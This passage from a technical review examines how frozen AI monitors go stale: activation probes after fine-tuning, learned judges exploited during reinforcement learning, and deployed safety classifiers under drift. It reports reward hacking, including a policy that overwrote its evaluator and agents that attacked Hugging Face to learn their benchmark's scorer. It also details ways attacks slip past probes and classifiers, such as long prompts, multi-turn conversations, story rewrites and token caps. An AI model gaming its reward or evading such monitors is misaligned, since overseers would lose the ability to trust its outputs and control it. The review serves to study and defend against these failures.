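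The personal-information probes were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. These rates include the quantized models. On the fine-tuned models alone, the personal-information probes had big drops in more than four in five tests. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations the probes relied on. But training the models to refuse unsafe requests left the refusal-compliance probes comparatively stable, so retraining a behaviour does not always make its probe stale.

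A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger loss for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. The high-stakes probes' AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of bad cases they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Duan's explanation for the gap is that quantization aims to preserve a model's output for every input, so it seems to leave the activations nearly in place. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, and it could have damaged the probes either by erasing the information they used or by moving it. To find out which, Duan trained new linear probes on the updated models in 42 tests. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which they could not have done if fine-tuning had erased the information. So in most cases the model still represented the distinction, but along a different direction from the one the frozen probe used.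 The study did not identify which directions moved.

Longer training can do more damage to frozen probes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), their performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Reversing a rotation of the activations corrected only about half of the drift, and correcting all of it also required stretching or skewing them. The two-dimensional example therefore simplifies what happens in a real model.

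### Predicting and repairing stale probes

An operator with many probes may not have time to retest them all after each update. Duan trained statistical models to predict each probe's loss from information available beforehand, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes' activations lay. Duan scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the predicted order of losses was exactly right, and compared them with a lookup table of average losses in similar cases.

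| Left out of the training data | Lookup table | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor did not beat the table by Duan's preset margin of 0.05 on an unseen model. The study had only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other. It was more useful for deciding which probes to test first. When 30% of the cases could be retested, using it to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods did. Duan recommends using it to set priorities and warns against using it to replace the retest.

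Duan's cheapest repair needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fits a map, A, that converts the new activations into the old ones. The frozen probe then scores the converted activation:

score = σ(w · Ax′ + b)

Here x′ is the activation from the updated model. In the two-dimensional example, A would turn every point 30° clockwise, so the old probe would work again.

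Duan tried this in 216 tests. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70. That is a fairly lenient standard, and the results were usually much better. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment restored them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

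The operator has to keep the old model to create the pairs, and Duan tested only updates that kept the same architecture. Realignment also restores the probe's old classifications, whether or not they are still correct. If both versions of the model represent a new kind of attack as an ordinary request, the repaired probe will miss it too. Hospitals faced a similar limit when they adapted sepsis models to new patients without knowing which of them had sepsis.

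### Describing an input by its angles to fixed examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes less dependent on one version of a model. They chose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and described each input by the angles between its activation and theirs. For anchor a, the angle is:

angle(x, a) = arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

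Here g joins the activations from several layers into one vector, and ‖g(x)‖ is the norm of that vector. The probe receives one angle per anchor instead of the activation itself. If an update applies the same rotation to every activation, the angles between them don't change. The number of angles is also the same for any model, so a developer can apply a probe trained on one model to another of a different size.

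To test whether probes go stale, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, using 256 or 512 examples. The probes had to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The table gives the range of average drops in AUROC, in points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Standard probes | Probes using angles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 3.3–4.2 |
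| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 0.1–1.2 |

The standard probes' losses are surprising because Duan used the same collection of prompts for the refusal-compliance monitor, which was the most stable of the four. Differences in the fine-tuning may explain this. Operators should not assume that a probe will stay accurate just because a similar one did in another study.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the angles. In the main test, the anchors' activations still came from the old model, so a rotation would have turned the new inputs' activations but not the anchors'. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model should have cancelled a shared rotation, but the results were mixed and sometimes worse. When Bakker and Louizos used angles from one layer at a time, the probes lost up to 13 points on Qwen2.5-7B, more than the standard probes did. The successful version combined six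 layers, while each standard probe used one, so some of its advantage may come from using more layers.

The method often worked between separately trained models. For example, on one dataset, probes that judged whether a model's replies were safe scored 86.4 when transferred from other models and 94.9 when trained on the model itself. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance on trivia questions, even though the two models' activations have the same length.

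A probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scoring 52.4. A new probe trained on that model scored 78.7, so the model's activations contained the information, but the old probe did not fit them. Without labelled examples from GPT-OSS-20B, an operator could not have known that the old probe had failed.

### Longer prompts to an unchanged Gemini

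A probe can also fail when the model stays the same but its users do something new. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. They tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, in which the harmful request came before, after or among whole code repositories.

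| Checker | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

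The linear probe failed because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, among 900,000 tokens of code that each score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but with enough code the attack still gets only a small share of the total weight.

The redesigned probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. A short attack can therefore set off the probe however much code surrounds it. Averaging within each run matters because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score highly. One design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

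Training on long prompts worked about as well as the redesign but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The redesign therefore saved the team most of the expense of collecting activations from long prompts, but someone first had to notice that prompt length was the problem.

It helped less with conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several turns, where it still missed about a quarter of the attacks. A run of ten tokens may contain nothing suspicious when only the whole conversation reveals the harmful purpose. Changing how a probe combines tokens also does not train it to recognise disguised attacks. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

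The researchers got their best results by using the probe's verdict in clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than either checker alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since used these findings in the probes that protect its public Gemini products.

### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, reported a probe that worked well on new inputs. Their prompts assigned a task to each of eight people or things, added distracting text and asked for the task of one of them. The models often gave the wrong answer even though a probe could recover the right one from their activations. To detect these errors, the researchers used a score equal to the probe's confidence if the probe and the model gave the same answer, and minus that confidence if they differed.

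They froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the distracting prose or the amount of interference. With each change, the score detected errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. The average advantage was 0.100 in AUROC, compared with 0.120 on the original kind of prompt. When two changes were combined, the advantage remained in five models but disappeared in OLMoE-1B-7B, where it had been smallest.

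This result does not show that the probe's own accuracy held up, because its advantage over another detector can stay the same while both get worse. The size of the advantage also depends on the comparison. On the original prompts, the score beat the model's confidence by 0.079 across 16 models, but it beat predictive entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty that needs no probe, by only 0.025, which is within the margin of error.

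### Why the results differ

Ravulapalli and colleagues never updated their models, and every prompt kept the same form, with the probe at the final token of the question, so their changes affected neither the model's internal directions nor the probe's position. Gemini was not updated either, but the prompts became so long that the step of combining tokens failed. Combining them differently fixed most of that problem without any long training examples. After fine-tuning, the probe's direction needs correcting, and a better way of averaging tokens would not do that.

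A probe can keep working after its model is retrained. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on later reasoning and chat models from four families, although the relevant direction had turned by up to 35°. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen when irrelevant variation is small. But thresholds set on one dataset did not work on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

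Where a probe reads the activations may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined probes for authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes transferred with little loss at the tokens of the text itself, but post-training had reorganised the activations where the model forms its answer. This may help explain the high rates of staleness in Duan's main tests, which used the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Moving the probe into the answer is unlikely to help, because in a smaller set of 12 tests Duan found a loss of 0.082 there, compared with 0.030 on the prompt.

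Some stages of training also change a model much more than others. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe accuracy on the open model OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the first stage of post-training, then levelled off over the next two. Retesting on a fixed schedule could miss such a jump. Duan instead recommends retesting the probes after every fine-tuning run, with quick spot checks after quantization.

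## Frozen judges in training: a policy that learns what the judge rewards

Duan's probes went out of date because fine-tuning for other purposes changed the models they monitored. A judge whose scores train a policy can go out of date more directly, because those scores determine how the policy changes. If the judge scores some bad outputs highly, training makes those outputs more common.

### How a score changes the policy

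In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the policy writes several responses to one prompt and the judge scores each one. Training then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Correctness affects training only through the score, so training reinforces a wrong response as strongly as a correct one if the judge gives both the same score.

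GRPO also divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which gives an accepted response more weight when few others are accepted. In a group of eight, a single accepted response gets a weight of about 2.5, while six accepted responses get about 0.5 each. A false acceptance therefore has the most influence on hard prompts, where it may be the only acceptance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model against several LLM judges and saw it exploit them only on hard prompts.

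The average reward can rise while the policy gets worse. Suppose a judge accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. At first it accepts 50% of responses, of which 10% are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 60%, of which 30% are wrong, and only 42% of all responses are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. If p is the share of responses the judge accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q), which falls whenever

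p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

They also worked out when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the policy's weights would have to move to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. Then q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative. It increases with q because common errors contribute more to each update, so an increase in errors can lead to further increases. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For example, correct proofs might tend to be longer than rejected ones, and padded wrong proofs longer still. If the first term is negative enough, q falls.

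*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the kind of error a judge makes matters more than how often it occurs. In one of these studies, training raised a model's score on a maths benchmark from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Random errors mostly slow learning because the policy cannot get more of them by changing its behaviour. In another study, one particular word could make the judge accept a wrong answer, and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct judge.

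### How far the policy has moved

Researchers commonly measure how far training has moved a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For each output y, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability π(y) and its old probability π₀(y), then average over the new policy's outputs:

KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Suppose a policy starts by choosing between two responses with equal probability, and training raises the probability of the first to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

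Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained reward models, which are learned judges, on labels from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. They then optimised language models against the smaller judges in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the larger model's score, which served as the true reward, followed these curves:

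best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge and the method. If α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the first formula, the true reward is 1.875 at d = 2.5 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.875 at d = 7.5 and to zero at d = 10. The smaller judge's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

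These constants are chosen for easy arithmetic. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 4,096 samples per prompt give a d of only about 2.7, and reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples.

True reward need not fall if the judge's errors are random. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) analysed a case in which the judge's score and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. After rescaling, true quality is ρ times the score plus unrelated noise. Selection depends only on the score, so the noise in the chosen response averages zero. The expected gain is therefore ρ times what a perfect judge would achieve, whatever the number of samples. A correlation of 0.5 halves the expected gain but doesn't make it negative. True reward can fall only if the judge's errors are concentrated among the responses it scores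 highest.

### A judge inside an image generator

Chen and Pan tested whether freezing a judge prevents this kind of failure. They used an image generator's own image-understanding component as the judge. The judge received the internal representation of each new image as input and scored how strongly the generator's language model answered "Yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt.

The experiment had four conditions. The judge scored either how well the image matched the prompt or how well the model could remove noise added to the image, and it used either the original weights or the weights that training was changing. All four conditions trained the same parts of the generator, so two conditions with the same kind of score differed only in the judge's weights. Training never adjusted the judge to give higher scores. A judge that shared weights with the generator changed only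 because training the generator changed those weights.

Each condition ran five times for 2,000 steps. The researchers then tested the policies on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts that checks whether the requested objects appear as described. The original model had scored 49.5 out of 100.

| What the judge scored | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval score | Variety of images (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
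| Match with prompt | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Match with prompt | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

Scores on a second benchmark, DPG-Bench, also fell with the prompt-matching judge, by 3.0 points when the judge was frozen and 3.9 when it was shared. The noise-removal judge made the images less varied but barely changed the GenEval scores, so training on a model's own scores does not always cause such a drop.

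The policies trained on prompt matching still produced coherent images. In one example, a white truck became a van. By the researchers' measure, the outputs were still typical of the original model, so a filter for unusual images would probably have missed the problem.

Freezing the judge fixes the score each image receives, but the policy can still learn to produce images that the judge wrongly scores highly. Suppose that for the prompt "a white truck" the judge gives a white van 9 points and a white truck 8. This error existed before training but hardly mattered, because the original policy rarely drew vans. Training then makes vans common. The frozen judge still gives the van 9 points, whereas a shared judge, which changes during training, might come to give it 12.

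The share of the damage due to exploitation depends on the measure. The GenEval loss under the frozen judge was about four fifths of the loss under the shared one. In a separate set of runs, the score from a panel of outside scorers fell by 0.58 under the frozen judge, about half the 1.19 drop under the shared one.

The frozen judge's agreement with the outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as d rose to 3.5. Part of this fall could have occurred without the judge becoming less reliable, because even two good judges may rank images differently if training makes all the images score about equally well.

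Chen and Pan then tried updating the judge between rounds of training. After every 2,000 steps, they had the judge label the current policy's images, retrained it on those labels without any outside correction, and froze it again. The judge's agreement with the panel recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within every round.

The outside panel is three frozen models, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, trained to predict which images people prefer. The fall to 0.18 is therefore a fall in agreement with other models, not with people. These models can also go out of date, especially if a policy trains on their scores. The benchmark results support the conclusion that the images got worse, although the benchmarks are also scored automatically.

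### Updating the judge along with the policy

Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small language model to write Python programs and found that the source of new labels for the judge made a large difference. Their learned judge was a deliberately weak regression on surface features of the code, fitted to 1,600 programs with known test results. In one run they froze it. In two others they refitted it every 25 steps on a tenth of the latest programs, using labels from an LLM in one and from running the tests in the other. A fourth run used the test results directly as the reward.

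| Reward during training | Judge's final score | Final test score | Best test score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Judge refitted on an LLM's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Judge refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The frozen judge gave its policy the highest score in the table, but the policy's programs passed almost none of the tests. Refitting the judge on the LLM's labels helped, even though those labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. Refitting it on test results helped more, and required testing only a tenth as many programs as the fourth run did.

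Even the policy rewarded by the tests ended well below its own best, so judge errors cannot explain the whole decline in the other runs. The table shows only one run per condition, and the judge was chosen because it was weak. The frozen judge failed at a d of about 1.2, much closer to the starting policy than in Chen and Pan's experiment, so a distance that is safe for one judge may be unsafe for another.

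A model can also improve by training on labels it produces itself. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained one model both to solve maths problems and to check the solutions, without an answer key. The model solves each problem many times. If most attempts agree, it treats the majority answer as correct and uses it to train both roles. If agreement is low, the model checks the leading answers and trains on the one it rates best, or skips the problem if none passes. At intermediate levels of agreement, it uses the majority answer without checking it. Across six benchmarks, the share of problems solved at the first attempt averaged 9.8 percentage points higher than with an earlier label-free method.

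This seems to conflict with the weakening recoveries in Chen and Pan's experiment, but the tasks differ. When many separate solutions reach the same number, their agreement is some evidence that it is right, whereas an image has no single answer for attempts to converge on. Li and colleagues also found that checking was more accurate than majority voting mainly where agreement was low, so the model could gain from its own checks. But if most attempts made the same mistake, training would reinforce it, and no outside label would correct the checker.

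*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) combines a learned judge with regular outside correction. The judge predicts from a half-finished response whether a program will accept the final answer. After every policy update, the method refits part of the judge on fresh responses that the program has checked, and trains it further if its AUROC drops too low. The best version of the method raised accuracy on four reasoning tasks by 4.7 to 14.2 points. The method also changed how the reward adjusts the policy, so the gains can't all be attributed to the refitting.

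New labels are most useful if they change which outputs the judge ranks highest. Reddy M and Karmakar corrected an LLM judge's scores with a curve fitted to test results, which cut the average error by about 30%. But such a correction keeps the scores in the same order, so best-of-n selection would still choose the same program. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate.

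Choosing which outputs to label can also matter. In a small synthetic task, 150 labels on programs the judge had selected improved the judge more than 1,500 labels on random programs did. This strategy had no advantage on real Python code, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Verifiers that are exactly correct

The same synthetic task shows how an exactly correct verifier performs under selection pressure. Each program was a short sequence of simple operations, such as adding one or doubling, and its true score was the share of eight input-output examples that it matched. The exact verifier ran the program on all eight, while a learned judge predicted the score from the sequence of operations. Reddy M and Karmakar used each to choose the best of up to 2,048 programs.

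With one program to choose from, the average true score was 0.079 whether the exact verifier or the learned judge did the choosing. As the number of programs grew, the true score rose steadily to 0.831 under the exact verifier. Under the learned judge, it peaked at around 512 programs and then fell to 0.104, even though the judge's own score kept rising.

The fall did not recur in a larger version with about ten billion possible programs. Results with a weak learned judge levelled off, while results with a stronger one were still improving at 4,096 programs, though they reached only 59% of the exact verifier's result. A learned judge may therefore hold up under as much optimization as a developer actually applies.

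An exact verifier stays accurate as the policy changes because it calculates the same quantity that defines success. A program can score well only by matching the examples, so there are no scoring errors that selection could reinforce. Distribution shift changes how often each kind of program appears, but a verifier that is right about every program makes no errors on any mixture of them. It can therefore stay frozen for as long as the definition of success stays the same.

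Few real tasks have such a verifier. A proof checker can correctly certify that a proof establishes a formal statement even if the statement does not express the problem its author had in mind. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, including empty statements and others that cannot be proved.

Software tests cover only some inputs. The Python programs in Reddy M and Karmakar's training experiment came from MBPP, a benchmark whose original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that inspection found only about half of those programs to be wrong, but the original tests are still not an exact verifier.

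A policy may also be able to tamper with its evaluation. In one study in the survey, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it, and it came to do so in 99.9% of its attempts. Only 1.2% of its solutions were correct. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their benchmark's scorer worked. A verifier's exactness is therefore useful only if the policy can't change the verifier or its inputs.

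### Outside checks as anchors

If no exact verifier is available, the developer needs information about correctness from outside the training record. Suppose two developers use the same policy and the same judge, but every response the judge accepts is correct for one developer and some are wrong for the other. The prompts, responses, scores and weight updates are identical, so no monitor limited to those records can tell the two cases apart. Moya and colleagues prove this for any judge that accepts all correct responses, and show that such a monitor can't be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct responses. A second model with its own knowledge of the subject could do better, because that knowledge comes from outside the training record.

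A modest number of checks may be enough. Chen and Pan let their judge change with the policy for the first 250 steps, then froze ("locked") it. From then on, they replaced the judge's scores with the outside panel's for a sixteenth of the images. These checks are called anchors. In some runs, the judge also scored each image with several levels of noise added, so an image had to match the prompt at every level to earn a high total.

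The last version in the table also chose which images to check. It compared the locked judge with the copy that kept changing with the policy. When the two differed more than usual, it sent the panel the three images in the group whose scores the changing copy had inflated most. It used the panel's corrections to adjust the scores of the other images.

| Reward during training | Images scored by outside models | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
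|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 49.5 | 76.9 | |
| Locked judge | None | 44.9 | 74.5 | 2.5 |
| Outside panel | All | 51.5 | 77.8 | 7.4 |
| A larger vision-language model | All | 56.0 | 79.0 | 10.4 |
| Locked judge with anchors | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 2.6 |
| The same, with noisy versions | 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 80.5 | 2.9 |
| The same, with targeted anchors | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 2.9 |

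Adding anchors to the locked judge turned a loss into a gain and took almost no extra time. Anchors raised the GenEval score by 9.5 points, compared with 4.1 for the noisy versions and 1.7 for the targeting. Targeting helped more when fewer images were checked, adding 3.4 points when the rate was one in 64. The repair also worked on Show-o2, a stronger generator, where the locked judge alone had lowered the score by 3.6 points.

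More outside scoring was not always better. When the panel scored every image, rather than one in 16 as anchors, the panel's score rose much further but GenEval was 2.9 points lower. The policy probably learned the panel's errors too. A developer who uses frozen outside models as anchors therefore still needs a test that is not used in training.

Many developers instead limit how far the policy can move by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. Chen and Pan tried seven settings, from no penalty to a strong one, with five runs each. Stronger penalties reduced the damage but also reduced learning. No run both raised the judge's score enough and kept the panel's score from falling too far.

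They concluded that anchors can achieve what a penalty cannot, but they tested the penalty with a shared judge and the anchors with a locked one. With a shared judge, anchors failed the panel's half of the test even when the panel scored a quarter of the images. Some of the anchors' advantage must therefore come from locking the judge.

Knowing when to check is also difficult. In the Python experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar expected the judge's measured error on newly tested programs to indicate how much the policy was exploiting the judge, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.06 across 15 updates. The updates still improved the policy, so regular checks can work even without a reliable warning signal.

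### Auditing a judge before training

A developer can look for exploitable errors before training starts. Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as empty symbols and stock opening phrases, and measured how often each judge accepted them. They also measured how often the starting policy produced each kind. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces the answer and the judge then accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

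exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × share of these that the judge accepts

Their training used 256 responses per step. If one kind of bad response makes up 2% of the total and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the policy receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A kind that makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The judge is worse at catching the second kind, but the policy is likely to exploit the first sooner.

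The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first kind of answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that kind in only six of the 12. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in any main run within the 300 training steps.

The audit applies to a rather artificial situation. Only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original policy fell into any of the 14 kinds, too few for exploitation to start, so the researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce them more often before training began. The results show which flaw a policy will exploit first once it produces such answers, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. An audit also covers only the kinds of answer that someone thought to test.

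Fixing one flaw in the judge may only lead the policy to exploit another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one kind of answer, and each time the policy came to exploit another kind. Exposure had correctly predicted which kind in three of the four runs.

Exposure measured at the start also goes out of date during training, because the policy changes even though the judge does not. In several runs, a second kind of answer, which the judge accepted more often than the first, had low exposure at the start but later overtook it. A developer would have to sample the policy again during training to anticipate the second exploit.

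## Safety classifiers and robot monitors: detecting that a fixed checker is out of date

Lyu and colleagues could sample their policy again because they controlled its training. The operator of a deployed safety classifier, which marks users' prompts as safe or unsafe, has less information and may wait days or weeks for correct labels. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% in the meantime, the classifier keeps returning scores as usual. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of falling accuracy in data the operator already has, beginning with the classifier's scores.

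### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. For every possible score x, it takes the share of each set that lies at or below x. The result is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = largest value of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) | over all x

Suppose a classifier's first five scores in service were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and its latest five are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

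| Score x | Reference scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

D is 0.6, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would go off. In the sliding-window version, the reference scores stay frozen while each new score replaces the oldest score in the recent set, and the monitor recalculates D. Five scores are too few in practice, because two sets of five from the same source would give a D of 0.6 or more about a third of the time.

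### 800 tests on four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested this alarm with windows of 100 and 200 scores on four classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two DeBERTa models about a hundredth of their size. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five changed sources: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with misleading strings of characters attached. There were 20 random repeats of each combination of window size, classifier and source, for a total of 800 tests.

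To set each threshold, the study ran 50 streams of harmless prompts and took the 97th percentile of the largest gap in each. All 800 test streams eventually set off the alarm. The study counted 694 of them (86.8%) as validated detections, because the alarm came after the change and a matching harmless stream did not set it off. The other 106 failed because of false alarms. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. Across both windows, the average delay ranged from 23.5 prompts for public jailbreaks with a DeBERTa model to 93.9 for Singlish with Llama Guard.

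The change in these tests was abrupt and affected every prompt. If only 10% of prompts change, the cumulative curve can move by at most 0.10, so it could cross one of the study's alarm thresholds, 0.292, only if random variation added to the shift. In simulations, the KS alarm detected at least 80% of changes only when they affected 20% or more of the prompts. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change affecting 4% of prompts, but it needed about 930 prompts to do so. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain, because two runs on mixed traffic gave 100% and 6.6%, and the study did not reconcile them.

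More varied harmless prompts can also set off the KS alarm. The study calibrated it for one DeBERTa model on a single collection of harmless prompts, then mixed in conversations, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the increase. The classifier had wrongly scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. The study removed those prompts before the test, but the scores of the remaining ones still differed from the reference. Had the misclassified prompts been left in, some of the alarms would have reflected a real fault in the classifier.

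### A change in scores can be harmless

According to the study, these results measure the detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. Most of the changed prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have scored them differently and set off the alarm. The tests with long texts show this more clearly, because the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 with nothing harmful in them. The alarm still went off, after fewer than 50 prompts on average for every classifier.

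The classifier can also fail without triggering the alarm. If a new kind of attack receives the same low scores as ordinary requests, the classifier misses all of it and D doesn't change. An alarm is therefore a good reason to label a sample of recent prompts, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the classifier is still accurate.

For long deployments, the study recommends a rolling reference, which replaces the oldest reference scores with newer ones. This reduces alarms caused by harmless drift, but a slow decline in the classifier would also become part of the reference.

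### Failures without an error message

A checker can stop working while its software keeps recording scores. To save money, an operator may cap the number of tokens a model writes, including its chain of thought. The study tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on rating the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a cap of 16 tokens, each model used all 16 on reasoning and returned an empty answer every time. With a cap of 500, the models gave valid scores for 299 of the 300 requests, with an AUROC of 1.

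Software that requires a number may replace an empty answer with a default. The study's program filled in 1.0, the highest risk score, which was largely why 12 of 31 models at first seemed to flag everything. A program that filled in 0 would have let every harmful prompt through.

A token cap that works in testing can fail in use. o3 needed 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the simple harmless prompts, but 117 for half of the harmful prompts with strings of characters attached. At 80 tokens, o3 would score almost all the harmless prompts, according to the study's fitted curve, but it scored only 13% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts also differed in length and wording, so harmfulness may not be the cause. If the cap was in place from the start, the KS alarm might not detect the problem, because the reference scores could contain the same default scores. A safer program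 records an empty answer as a checker failure.

The study found another silent failure in a repair that needed no new labels. The method gave each prompt a set of one or more possible labels, meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. After an alarm, it was supposed to give more weight to old examples that resembled the new prompts. But for three of the four classifiers, it separated old from new so completely that every old example got the same minimum weight, and the repair had almost no effect. Compressing the classifier's internal representation of each prompt to 32 numbers helped. On public jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard's label sets that contained the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

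### When two checkers agree

An operator can also run two checkers on the same cases and investigate when they disagree. If there are only two possible verdicts, each disagreement means that exactly one checker is wrong. Let d be the share of cases on which they disagree and s the share on which both are wrong. Then:

average error rate of the two checkers = d/2 + s

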